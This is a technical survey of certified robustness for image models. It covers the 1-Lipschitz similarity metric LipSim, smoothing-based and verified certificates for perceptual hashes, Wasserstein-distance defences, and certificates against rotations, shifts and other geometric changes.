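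## Building a similarity measure with a proven bound

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network, LipSim, to imitate DreamSim. They could then prove that a small L2 change to an image alters its LipSim distances only slightly, a guarantee that adversarial training can't give. LipSim matches human judgments less often than DreamSim does, and its guarantees cover only small changes.

### Why DreamSim has no useful bound

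DreamSim's three encoders are transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm.

A layer with three one-number tokens, t, s and −s, shows why. If all the learned weights are 1, the first token's output is an average of the three tokens in which each counts in proportion to exp(t × its value). At t = 0 all three count equally, so the output is 0, and its rate of change with respect to t is (1 + 2s²)/3. This is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single number bounds the rate for every s.

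Pixel values have a limited range, so an encoder can still have a finite Lipschitz constant on real images. But the known bounds for one attention layer grow with the number and size of the tokens, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, and a bound for the whole network multiplies the bounds of its layers. Brau and colleagues describe a fix that computes the attention weights from squared distances between tokens. This gives a finite constant, but the bound still gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Transformers also usually divide each token by its own standard deviation, which can amplify a token without limit when its entries are nearly equal.

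### Copying DreamSim into a 1-Lipschitz network

LipSim uses 20 convolutional layers and 7 dense ones, all of a type called SLL. Each computes

x − 2W D⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b),

where σ is the ReLU and D is a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry of D is the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of WᵀW. If the input changes by h and the output of σ changes by s, the squared length of the change in the layer's output is

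‖h‖² − 4(Wᵀh)·(D⁻¹s) + 4‖W D⁻¹s‖².

ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, so the middle product is at least s·(D⁻¹s). The row sums make D large enough that ‖W D⁻¹s‖² is at most s·(D⁻¹s). The last two terms therefore sum to at most zero, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz for any W. For a scalar input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2max(0, x) = −|x|.

The first stage of training is distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Ghazanfari and colleagues used DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs as targets and needed no class labels. They also gave the student copies of the photographs with altered brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, and trained it to embed each copy close to the original so that it would respond more to content than to colour.

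A 1-Lipschitz student can't copy DreamSim everywhere, because an L2 change of 1.0 in an image can move DreamSim's embedding by more than 1. It doesn't need to, because LipSim is meant to remove those large movements. Two different 224-by-224 photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2 are about 78 apart in L2, while two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The constraint therefore allows ordinary photographs to have embeddings that are far apart, though training may not find a network that separates them well.

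DreamSim's cosine distance compares only the directions of embeddings, so it can magnify small differences between short ones. Two perpendicular vectors of length 0.1 are 0.14 apart, but scaling both to length 1 puts them 1.41 apart. LipSim projects each embedding onto the unit ball, which shortens vectors longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. This never moves two embeddings further apart. To make short embeddings rare, the network adds a fixed vector to all of them before the projection. However, the further this shift moves the embeddings from the origin, the closer together the projection brings them.

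In the second stage, Ghazanfari and colleagues fine-tuned the network on NIGHTS with DreamSim's hinge loss, but raised the required margin from 0.05 to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. In the earlier example with distances of 0.28 and 0.30, raising the margin to 0.5 increases the loss from 0.03 to 0.48.

### The bound and the certified radius

Let f(x) be the projected embedding, and suppose for now that it always has length 1. The distance between images x and y is then d(x, y) = 1 − f(x)·f(y). If x changes by δ,

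|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| = |(f(x + δ) − f(x))·f(y)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The first inequality holds because f(y) has length 1, and the second because f is 1-Lipschitz. An L2 change of 0.1 to one image therefore moves its distance from any other image by at most 0.1. If an attacker alters both images, the limits on the two changes add.

A tighter bound applies to the distance between an image and an altered copy of it. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so d(x, x + δ) is at most ‖δ‖²/2. This bound is 0.01 for an L2 change of 36/255 and 0.5 for a change of 1.0. Attacks of size 1.0 moved DreamSim by about 0.6 on average, while LipSim's distances in the same test stayed close to zero.

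On NIGHTS, LipSim has to choose which of two versions, x₀ and x₁, is closer to a reference x. If people prefer x₁, the margin is

M = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) = f(x)·(f(x₁) − f(x₀)).

A change δ to the reference lowers this by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖, so LipSim's choice is certain to stay the same within

certified radius = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖.

Suppose the preferred version is at distance 0.20, the other is at 0.30, and their embeddings are 0.4 apart. The radius is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Treating the two distances as ordinary class scores would give only 0.1 / 2 = 0.05, because that formula must cover versions at opposite points on the sphere. The larger radius is the distance from f(x) to the hyperplane halfway between the two versions, as in Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier. This radius assumes that the attacker alters only the reference.

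### Embeddings that are too short

The proof assumes that f has length 1 throughout the certified ball. f(x) has length 1 exactly when g(x), the embedding before projection, has length at least 1. If g(x) is shorter, LipSim abstains. Ghazanfari and colleagues report that this never happened on NIGHTS, but they checked only the images in the dataset, not the altered images around them.

A stricter check at the original image would cover the whole ball. Since g is 1-Lipschitz, a change of size ε can shorten the embedding by at most ε, so a length of at least 1 + ε is enough. For a radius of 108/255, the required length is 1.424. The network already computes this length, so the check adds almost no computation, but the paper doesn't report how many images would pass it.

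The certified choices on NIGHTS remain valid without it, although an attacker could make LipSim abstain. LipSim's choice depends only on the sign of f(x + δ)·(f(x₁) − f(x₀)), which rescaling f(x + δ) can't change. The projection is also 1-Lipschitz for short vectors, so the radius is valid as long as the three original images pass the simpler check.

The limit on the distances themselves needs the stricter check. If ‖g(x)‖ is exactly 1, a change of 108/255 might shift a distance by 0.434, above the limit of 0.424. A change slightly larger than 1 could reverse the embedding's direction, making the distance between the original and its altered copy 2, the largest possible.

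### How well LipSim agrees with people

The certified score is the percentage of NIGHTS triplets on which LipSim matches human judgments and provably still matches them under any L2 change of the given size to the reference. The table shows the versions that copied DreamSim.

| Score | Training margin 0.2 | Training margin 0.4 | Training margin 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images | 85.58 | 83.33 | 82.89 |
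| Certified at 36/255 | 62.88 | 65.40 | 66.39 |
| Certified at 72/255 | 35.36 | 43.69 | 44.90 |
| Certified at 108/255 | 11.18 | 21.11 | 23.46 |

DreamSim scores 96.16% on unaltered images, more than ten points above the most accurate LipSim. Ghazanfari and colleagues also tried other teachers. DreamSim gave the best certified score only at 36/255, although they concluded that it was best overall. A student of OpenCLIP did better at the larger bounds, reaching 45.12% at 72/255 and 25.38% at 108/255.

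Attacks do much less damage than the certificates allow for. The most accurate version kept 82.89% agreement under an L2 attack of size 0.5, 79.82% at 1.0 and 72.20% at 2.0, while DreamSim had 0.93% at 2.0. But the same version's certified score is only 11.18% at 108/255, or 0.424. Much of this gap probably arises because the proof assumes the worst case, in which the embedding changes as much as the pixels do.

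The attack results may be somewhat optimistic, however. For attacks of L2 size 3.0, Ghazanfari and colleagues measured 61.84%, but *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* found 46.6% for the version trained with the same margin. The two tests also gave different results on unaltered images, 85.58% and 88.5%, so a stronger attack can't fully explain the gap. In the later test, the version trained with a margin of 0.5 scored 53.1% under attack, while an adversarially trained CLIP model with no proven bound scored 84.5%.

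LipSim does worse on images unlike those in NIGHTS. On BAPPS, which Ghazanfari and colleagues didn't use for fine-tuning, the version with the largest margin agreed with the majority 74.29% of the time, against 78.47% for DreamSim. Its certified scores at the three radii were 31.20%, 15.07% and 6.77%, less than half of those on NIGHTS. When used to detect explicit images by their nearest labelled neighbour, LipSim found 65.8% of them before any attack, while DreamSim found 95.6%. An L∞ attack of 8/255 lowered LipSim's rate to 26.2%. Such an attack can change a 224-by-224 image by about 12 in L2 distance, far beyond any radius LipSim certifies.

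### A certificate in both distances

These certificates concern the stability of LipSim's distances under L2 changes, not a classifier's labels. But LipSim's embedding could serve as the frozen embedding of a certified classifier. If h is a 1-Lipschitz head and F(x) = h(f(x)), then for any two images

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

The first inequality gives a certificate in LipSim's embedding distance, and the two inequalities together give one in L2 distance. Both certificates have radius M / √2, where M is the margin, so a margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.283 in each distance.

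With DreamSim or LPIPS, an attacker can move an image out of the perceptual ball with an invisible pixel change. With this metric, the L2 ball lies inside the perceptual ball of the same radius, so no L2 change smaller than 0.283 can do that. The perceptual ball can also contain images much further away in L2, which an ordinary L2 certificate would not cover. The head's certificate does not require checking the length of g(x), because the projection never increases distances. Only converting the radius to a cosine distance (here 0.04) requires embeddings of length 1.

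The combined classifier is a 1-Lipschitz network with most of its layers frozen, so its certified accuracy in L2 would probably be lower than that of networks like LipNeXt, which can train every layer for the task. One test suggests that LipSim keeps less class information than DreamSim. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Ghazanfari and colleagues labelled each image by its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. The labels were correct for 85.32% of images with LipSim and 99.03% with DreamSim. They computed no certificates for these labels, but with a single nearest neighbour, Voráček and Hein's hyperplane formula would have given a radius valid in both distances.

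Errors in LipSim would also affect the perceptual certificate. For example, training the network to ignore colour changes may have put visibly recoloured images inside the ball.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination. Khan and colleagues come closest, but they didn't prove a Lipschitz bound for their embedding, and they trained it on class labels rather than human judgements of similarity. An experiment with LipSim would need to report certified accuracy under both distances and have people check which images the perceptual balls contain.

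### Smoothing an existing model

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) introduces a method that doesn't require retraining the model. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half the outputs. For a given L2 change to the input, it certifies a limit on how far this centre can move, measured by a chosen output distance, which may be perceptual.

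Suppose a ball of radius R around the original centre contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every permitted input. At an altered input, the smallest ball containing half the outputs then has a radius of at most R. Since one ball holds more than half of the outputs there and the other holds at least half, they must share an output, and the triangle inequality puts their centres at most 2R apart. R comes from the bound used in randomized smoothing. If the input changes by as much as the noise level σ, a ball that holds a little over 84% of the outputs at the original input still holds more than half at the altered one.

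Finding the smallest ball exactly is too hard in general, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the limit to 3R. For LPIPS without the square root, the limit is 10R, because squared distances satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two. Taking the root first would lower the multiplier from 10 to only 9, since tripling a distance multiplies its square by nine.

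Kumar and Goldstein tested the LPIPS version on BigGAN, a network that generates images from 128 numbers. They allowed L2 changes of 0.01 to 0.05 in those numbers and bounded the resulting change in the image. Each certificate took about three minutes and held with 99% confidence. The method could also smooth DreamSim's embedding without a Lipschitz bound on the encoder, but this would take thousands of passes per image, and the smoothed embedding would need a new comparison with human judgements. LipSim needs one pass per image, and its bound holds with certainty.

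### Certified perceptual hashes

Platforms use perceptual hashes to find copies of known images, such as illegal ones. Two images match if their hashes differ by less than a threshold. An attacker can evade the system by altering a known image until it no longer matches, or cause a collision by making an unrelated image match.

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with 3 million parameters to imitate PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash of 144 numbers. It computed a range for every value inside the network instead of holding the Lipschitz constant to 1. For example, if an input lies between −1 and 2 and passes through weights of 2, 3 and 4, with a ReLU after each of the first two, the output must lie between 0 and 48. Training narrows the final ranges so that an altered image's hash provably stays within the matching threshold.

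Yang and colleagues certified all 10,000 of their 64-by-64 test photographs against evasion by L∞ changes of up to 8/255 and by L2 changes of up to 0.2. An adversarially trained version had a certified rate of 0.01% at the same L∞ radius. This task is easier than certifying a classifier, because the threshold of 1,800 lets each of the 144 numbers change by 12.5 on average.

Yang and colleagues also tried to certify that different images keep different hashes, which LipSim's bound can't do. Their verifier works backwards from a hash to a region that contains every image that could produce a similar hash, then checks whether the regions of two images overlap. The verifier was too slow for the photograph network. They certified 95.41% of cases on MNIST with a four-layer network, but searched only within 96/255 of each test image. On photographs, attacks with an average L2 size of about 10.7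 still caused collisions 18.69% of the time.

DualShield, the defence in *Double Down on Defense* (August 2026), works with existing hashes. Before publishing a reference image, the platform changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make later copies easier to match. When someone uploads an image, the platform compares many noisy copies of the upload and the reference, then takes a majority vote. This smoothing alone gave an average certified L2 radius of 0.252 across eight hashing systems, and changing the references raised it to 0.299. That is almost exactly the most that 5,000 noisy comparisons at σ = 0.10 can certify, even if every one is a match, so more samples or more noise might certify larger changes. The altered references can look noticeably different from the originals, with an SSIM of 0.700 for one hash.

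Radii on images of different sizes are hard to compare, so the table also spreads each L2 change evenly over all pixel values.

| Method | Largest L2 radius reported | Image size | Change per value, in brightness levels | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LipSim | 0.424 | 224 × 224 | 0.28 | about 10 to 13 points of agreement on NIGHTS |
| CertPHash | 0.2 | 64 × 64 | 0.46 | about 6 hours of training on one GPU |
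| DualShield | 0.299 (average) | 512 × 512 | 0.09 | 5,100 noisy comparisons per pair |

DualShield's guarantee covers only changes to the uploaded image and holds with 99.9% confidence. In tests with attacks much larger than the guarantee covers, the defence cut the success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system from 98.6% to 11.8%, averaged over L2 sizes of 40, 90 and 180.

The DualShield tests also included two CertPHash models, with larger images and a different matching threshold than Yang and colleagues had used. The model that imitates PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. The one that imitates PDQ, Facebook's hash, matched 100%, yet its average certified radius against evasion was 0.128 before DualShield was added. A hash that matches everything is impossible to evade, so a certificate against evasion means little without the collision rate.

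## Certificates for moved pixels and geometric changes

A distance can go beyond pixel norms without learned features by explicitly describing how one image turns into another. The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move and how far. Certificates for rotations, shifts and similar changes measure the change itself, in degrees, pixels or percent.

### The cost of moving brightness

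The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a substance that can flow from pixel to pixel. It first scales each image so that its pixel values add up to 1. A transport plan Π then states how much brightness Π(p, q) travels from each position p to each position q, and moving an amount m over t pixels costs m · t. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one image into the other:

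W(x, y) = min over Π of Σ Π(p, q) · ‖p − q‖.

If a vertical white line ten pixels long on a black image shifts sideways by one pixel, ten pixels turn black and ten turn white. With black as 0 and white as 1, the L2 distance between the two images is √20 ≈ 4.47. A 15-pixel shift changes just as many values, so its L2 distance is the same. Wasserstein distance compares the images after scaling each to a total brightness of 1, so each white pixel holds 0.1. The distance is then 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 for the one-pixel shift and 10 × 0.1 × 15 = 15 for the 15-pixel shift.

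The shifted checkerboard is also at distance 1 from the original, out of a possible 44 or so for images of that size, whereas in L2 the two boards are as far apart as they can be. But the Wasserstein distance still ranks the board with a 4-by-4 white patch painted in the middle as closer, at roughly 0.2, because painting the patch moves only about 1.5% of the brightness. Moving a whole picture by one pixel gives a distance of 1 however little people notice it, while a conspicuous mark can give a far smaller distance if it contains little of the brightness. The scaling also removes overall brightness, so a photograph and a copy half as bright are at distance zero.

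### Adding noise to the flow

In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) gave what was, to their knowledge, the first certified defence for the Wasserstein distance. They describe a change to an image as a set of brightness flows between neighbouring pixels. If three pixels in a row have brightness (1, 0, 0), moving all the brightness to the last pixel takes a flow of 1 across each of the two borders, and the total of 2 equals the Wasserstein distance. In two dimensions, many sets of flows produce the same image. Levine and Feizi prove that the smallest total flow equals the Wasserstein distance when travel between pixels is measured along rows and columns.

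Their classifier uses randomized smoothing, but adds the noise to the flow across every border (1,512 of them in a 28-by-28 image) instead of to the pixels. Flows add up, so an attack with a total flow of ρ only shifts the noise by ρ in L1, the sum of absolute differences. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, and a shift of ρ can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ). If the top class has probability p, and the plan measures travel in straight lines, this gives

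certified radius = (σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0115.

Adding noise to the flow between neighbouring pixels degrades an image less than adding independent noise to each pixel. Inside a 10-by-10 patch, any brightness that leaves one pixel enters its neighbour, so only flow across the 40 pixel borders on the patch's edge changes its total brightness. If each noise term has variance σ², the variance of that total is 40σ², compared with 100σ² for pixel noise.

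On MNIST, with σ = 0.01, the classifier labelled 97.98% of images correctly and had a median certified radius of 0.0132. The best median radius with pixel noise was 0.0062. On CIFAR-10, where brightness may move only within its own colour channel, the largest median radius was 0.000223, with 77.57% accuracy.

These radii are tiny. The MNIST radius covers moving 1.3% of the brightness by one pixel, or shifting the whole digit by about 1/76 of a pixel. More certainty about p would not help much, since with σ = 0.01, the radius is only about 0.02 even when all 10,000 copies get the same label.

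The CIFAR-10 certificate also covers little that an L2 certificate would miss. Moving an amount m of brightness lowers one pixel by m and raises another by m, which is a change of √2 · m in L2, and it costs at least m. If the original pixel values add up to S and the total stays the same, then

‖x − x′‖ ≤ √2 · S · W(x, x′).

S is about 1,450 for a typical CIFAR-10 image, so a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.000223 lies inside an L2 ball of radius 0.46.

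The classifiers may be much more robust than their certificates guarantee. On MNIST, the median attack that fooled the smoothed classifier was about a hundred times larger than the median certified radius, though a stronger attack might narrow that gap. Adversarial training withstood large attacks better than smoothing did. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) later applied the same smoothing to time series with limited success. The smoothing gave no reasonable defence against changes of about 0.06.

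### Measuring a change by its parameters

Rotating an image by 10° can move it very far in L2, but a single number, the angle, describes the change. A geometric certificate therefore proves that the label stays the same throughout a range of parameters, such as every rotation of up to 10° in either direction.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, extend randomized smoothing to such parameters. The simplest case is a transformation φ whose parameters add up when someone applies it twice:

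φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β).

Shifts by whole pixels satisfy this rule if the image is mirrored beyond its edges. Gaussian blur also satisfies it if its strength is measured as the squared width of the blur. For example, blurring with strength 4 and then strength 9 is the same as blurring once with strength 13.

TSS certifies shifts by replacing the pixel noise of ordinary smoothing with random shifts. An attacker's shift only changes the value on which the random shifts are centred, so the usual smoothing formula applies, with σ in pixels. With σ = 30, a top class at 90% and a runner-up at 10%, the certificate covers shifts of up to 38 pixels.

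On ImageNet, TSS certified 50.0% of test images for shifts of up to 100 pixels, and 70.0% for brightness changes of up to 40% of the full range. Attacks within the same brightness range reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%. But the brightness certificate assumes that pixel values can exceed the normal range. Real software clips them to that range, a step Li and colleagues did not include.

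### Rotation and interpolation error

Image rotations don't add exactly as shifts do. A rotated pixel rarely lands on the centre of another pixel, so software usually blends the four nearest values using bilinear interpolation. Rotating by 15° twice blends the values twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30°. Applying the proof for shifts to rotations would leave out this difference.

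TSS handles it by rotating the image to many closely spaced angles and certifying an L2 ball around each copy, with ordinary Gaussian noise on the pixels. Let R be the smallest of these L2 radii, and let

M = the largest value, over all angles α in the range, of the L2 distance from φ(x, α) to the nearest copy.

If M < R, every rotated image lies inside a certified ball. To bound M, TSS measures the squared distance at more angles between the copies and uses a limit on its rate of change to bound how much higher it could be between those angles. If the measured values are at most 0.04 and the squared distance could be at most 0.05 higher between them, then M is at most √0.09 = 0.3, so a radius of 0.31 at every copy is enough. The bound on M does not depend on the classifier, and computing it took under two seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 556 copies.

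Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, certify robustness without adding noise. Their system, DeepG, finds two straight lines for each pixel that enclose its value over a range of rotation angles. For one pixel of an MNIST digit rotated by an angle a between 0 and 45°, DeepG samples five angles and fits the line 1.07 − 0.90a, with a in radians, below the five pixel values. The true value may fall below this line between the samples. DeepG proves that it does so by at most 0.10, including a tolerance of 0.02, and lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90a. A verifier carries the bounds for all pixels through the network and checks that the correct class always scores highest.

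DeepG bounds the final pixel values, so its bounds account for interpolation. It can also treat several transformations as one function, so a single proof can cover rotation, scaling, shearing, brightness and contrast. Its bounds are loose because the lines enclose many images that no rotation produces, and the network may get some of these wrong.

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) smooths over displacement fields, which assign every pixel its own small movement. A field can describe a rotation, a local bend or a shift of one patch, and its size is the L2 norm of all the movements. This general version certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels. But shifting all 1,024 positions by t pixels gives a field of size 32t, so this radius covers shifts of the whole image by at most a sixteenth of a pixel.

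DeformRS certifies much larger changes when it restricts the fields to a few parameters. Six parameters cover all affine changes, which include rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts, and eight parameters describe a family of smooth ripples. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a certified accuracy of 50.41% against any combination of rotation up to 10°, scaling up to 20% and shifts up to 5 pixels.

The proof adds the attacker's parameters to the random ones and then interpolates once, from the original image. It does not cover an attacker who submits an already rotated image, because the classifier then interpolates a second time. Alfarra and colleagues note that their threat model differs from those of TSS and DeepG. Their model fits an uploaded file less well than a simulator, where the attacker chooses a pose and the system renders the image from it.

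Some changes, such as zoom blur and pixelation, have no convenient formula. For these, *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate the transformation. This surrogate encodes the image and the transformation's parameters separately, adds the two codes and decodes the sum into an image. Adding noise to both the parameters and the code makes a smoothing proof possible. The certified radius shrinks if the surrogate's response to the parameters varies too much between settings.

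GSmooth covers the widest range of changes of the four methods, but its proof applies to the surrogate's version of the blur, so the certificate holds for the real blur only if the two versions are close enough. Hao and colleagues derive an error bound and conclude that the difference can be ignored in practice. This is a weaker guarantee than TSS gives for rotation, where the proof for each image includes the bound on M.

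### Certified accuracy under rotation

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classifies correctly and certifies for every rotation of up to 10° in either direction. Balunović and colleagues report certifying 87.8% of the images that their network labels correctly without rotation. Those images are 71.2% of the total, so the certified share of all images is 62.5%. Super-DeepG is a 2026 successor to DeepG.

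| Method | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepG | 62.5% | certain |
| Super-DeepG, network from DeepG | 65.0% | certain |
| Super-DeepG, network trained for geometric certificates | 63.1% | certain |
| TSS | 70.6% | 99.9% confidence |
| DeformRS | 91.8% | 99.9% confidence, one interpolation only |

The first two results come from 100 images each and have a sampling error of about ±9 points, so the differences among DeepG, Super-DeepG and TSS are too small to rank the three methods. DeformRS has a much better result, but on an easier problem.

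The main progress since 2019 has been in speed. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier that is 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. It replaces DeepG's sloping lines with fixed upper and lower limits on each pixel, which works well on networks trained for it but poorly on others. On the network from DeepG, it certified at most 23% of CIFAR-10 images at ±10°, however finely it divided the range of angles.

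Super-DeepG, from *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), keeps the sloping lines. It uses the fact that the best line under a set of samples always touches at least one of them, so a graphics processor can try every sample at once, for all pixels in parallel, instead of solving a separate optimization problem for each pixel. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image at ±10° took 1.9 seconds, compared with about 2,390 seconds for DeepG on an ordinary processor. On a network without geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, for rotations of up to 5°.

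*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) presents a slower method that encloses each pixel value with several line segments instead of one. When both methods divided a range of ±30° on MNIST into 6° steps, it certified 91% of images and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With 1° steps, Super-DeepG certified 98% and was still much faster.

Only smoothing has produced rotation certificates on full-size ImageNet photographs. TSS certified 30.4% of the photographs at ±30°, usually taking between 200 and 2,000 seconds per image. For scaling of up to 30%, it certified 26.4%, but the noise used in smoothing reduced its accuracy on unaltered images to 50.8%. An undefended network had about the same accuracy, 49.8%, under the attacks that Li and colleagues tried. The most recent work on smoothing for such changes is *Randomized Manifold Smoothing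 for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026).

### One family of changes at a time

For the perceptual problem, these certificates have a clear advantage over LPIPS or DreamSim because a 10° rotation is the same change on every photograph. A fixed formula defines the change, so an attacker can't find an image that counts as a 1° rotation of the original but looks completely different.

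These certificates don't measure how visible a change is. Most people would notice a rotation of 10° immediately. The certificate is useful because the rotated picture still shows the same thing, but this is true only up to a point. DeformRS certified at least 80% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 100°. A handwritten 6 turned by 90° one way can look like a 9 turned by 90° the other way, so this radius is probably too large for some digits, just as an L2 radius can be.

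The larger problem is that these certificates don't cover images outside the transformation family. If the distance between two images is the angle that rotates one into the other, it is infinite for almost every pair. A rotated photograph with one altered pixel is usually no longer an exact rotation of the original, so a pure rotation certificate does not cover it. TSS can also certify small additional pixel changes. On ImageNet, it certified 26.6% of images for rotations of up to 30° together with brightness changes of up to 20% and any further L2 change of up to 0.05. That L2 bound is about a third of the usual benchmark radius of 36/255.

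Separate certificates for two changes don't guarantee that the label will hold when both changes are made together. Suppose the correct class leads by 1, each degree of rotation reduces the lead by 0.08, and each percent of extra brightness reduces it by 0.02. Rotating by 10° leaves a lead of 0.2, and so does brightening by 40%, so each range is safe on its own. Doing both gives a lead of −0.6, and the label changes. With smoothing, the separate certificates may not apply to the same classifier, because voting over shifted copies produces a different classifier from voting over blurred copies.

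A joint proof has to cover all parameters at once, and the ranges it can certify shrink quickly as parameters are added. On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 80.8% of images for shifts of up to 20 pixels and 82.4% for contrast and brightness changes of up to 40%. It certified 58.2% for shifts, contrast, brightness and blur combined, even with shifts limited to 5 pixels and contrast and brightness changes limited to 10%. DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly labelled MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30°, but only 34.0% for rotations of up to 5° combined with small changes of scale, contrast and brightness. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tests popular ImageNet networks on combined rotation, shifts and scaling, which still involves only four parameters.

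Some robustness carries over to other changes, but without a guarantee. Li and colleagues tested their combined model on severe fog, snow, frost and other corruptions that it was not certified against. On CIFAR-10 it scored 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an undefended network and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions. On ImageNet it scored 21.9%, below AugMix's 25.7%.

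### Using a 1-Lipschitz network

Nobody appears to have published any of these certificates for a 1-Lipschitz network. In DeepG and TSS, "Lipschitz" describes how fast pixels change with the angle, not how fast the classifier's scores change with the image. *General Lipschitz* (2023) smooths its classifier over the transformation's parameters and covers only transformations where applying the transformation twice equals applying it once with another parameter, which excludes interpolated rotation.

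The combination is mathematically possible. The inequality with √2 · S converts an L2 radius r into a Wasserstein radius of r / (√2 · S). Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.424. For an image of typical brightness, this gives a Wasserstein radius of about 0.0002, which is close to Levine and Feizi's median and requires no sampling.

For shifts by whole pixels, a program can test every shifted copy, since there are finitely many. For rotation, the argument behind TSS requires only a certified L2 radius at each sampled angle, which a 1-Lipschitz network provides without noise, but it can require many copies. The slightly shifted and rotated dog and horse pictures were at least 15.83 from their originals in L2. Balls of radius 36/255 are 0.282 across, so covering the path to such an image takes at least 57 of them. That is feasible for one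 parameter, but three parameters that each needed 57 steps would require about 185,000 passes per image.

The model must also label each of those copies correctly, with a large enough margin. On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of unaltered photographs at 36/255, so a certificate built from balls of that size could not cover more. Smaller balls would raise this limit but require more copies.

Covering the path of rotated images with L2 balls is stricter than necessary, because it requires the network to be stable against every small pixel change along the path, when the attacker can only rotate the image. For brightness changes, a designer can avoid this by subtracting each image's mean pixel value before passing the image to the network. Adding the same amount to every pixel then has no effect, provided no values are clipped, and the L2 certificate remains valid because the subtraction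 is 1-Lipschitz. Rotation has no equally simple fix, because interpolating onto the pixel grid slightly changes the pixel values.
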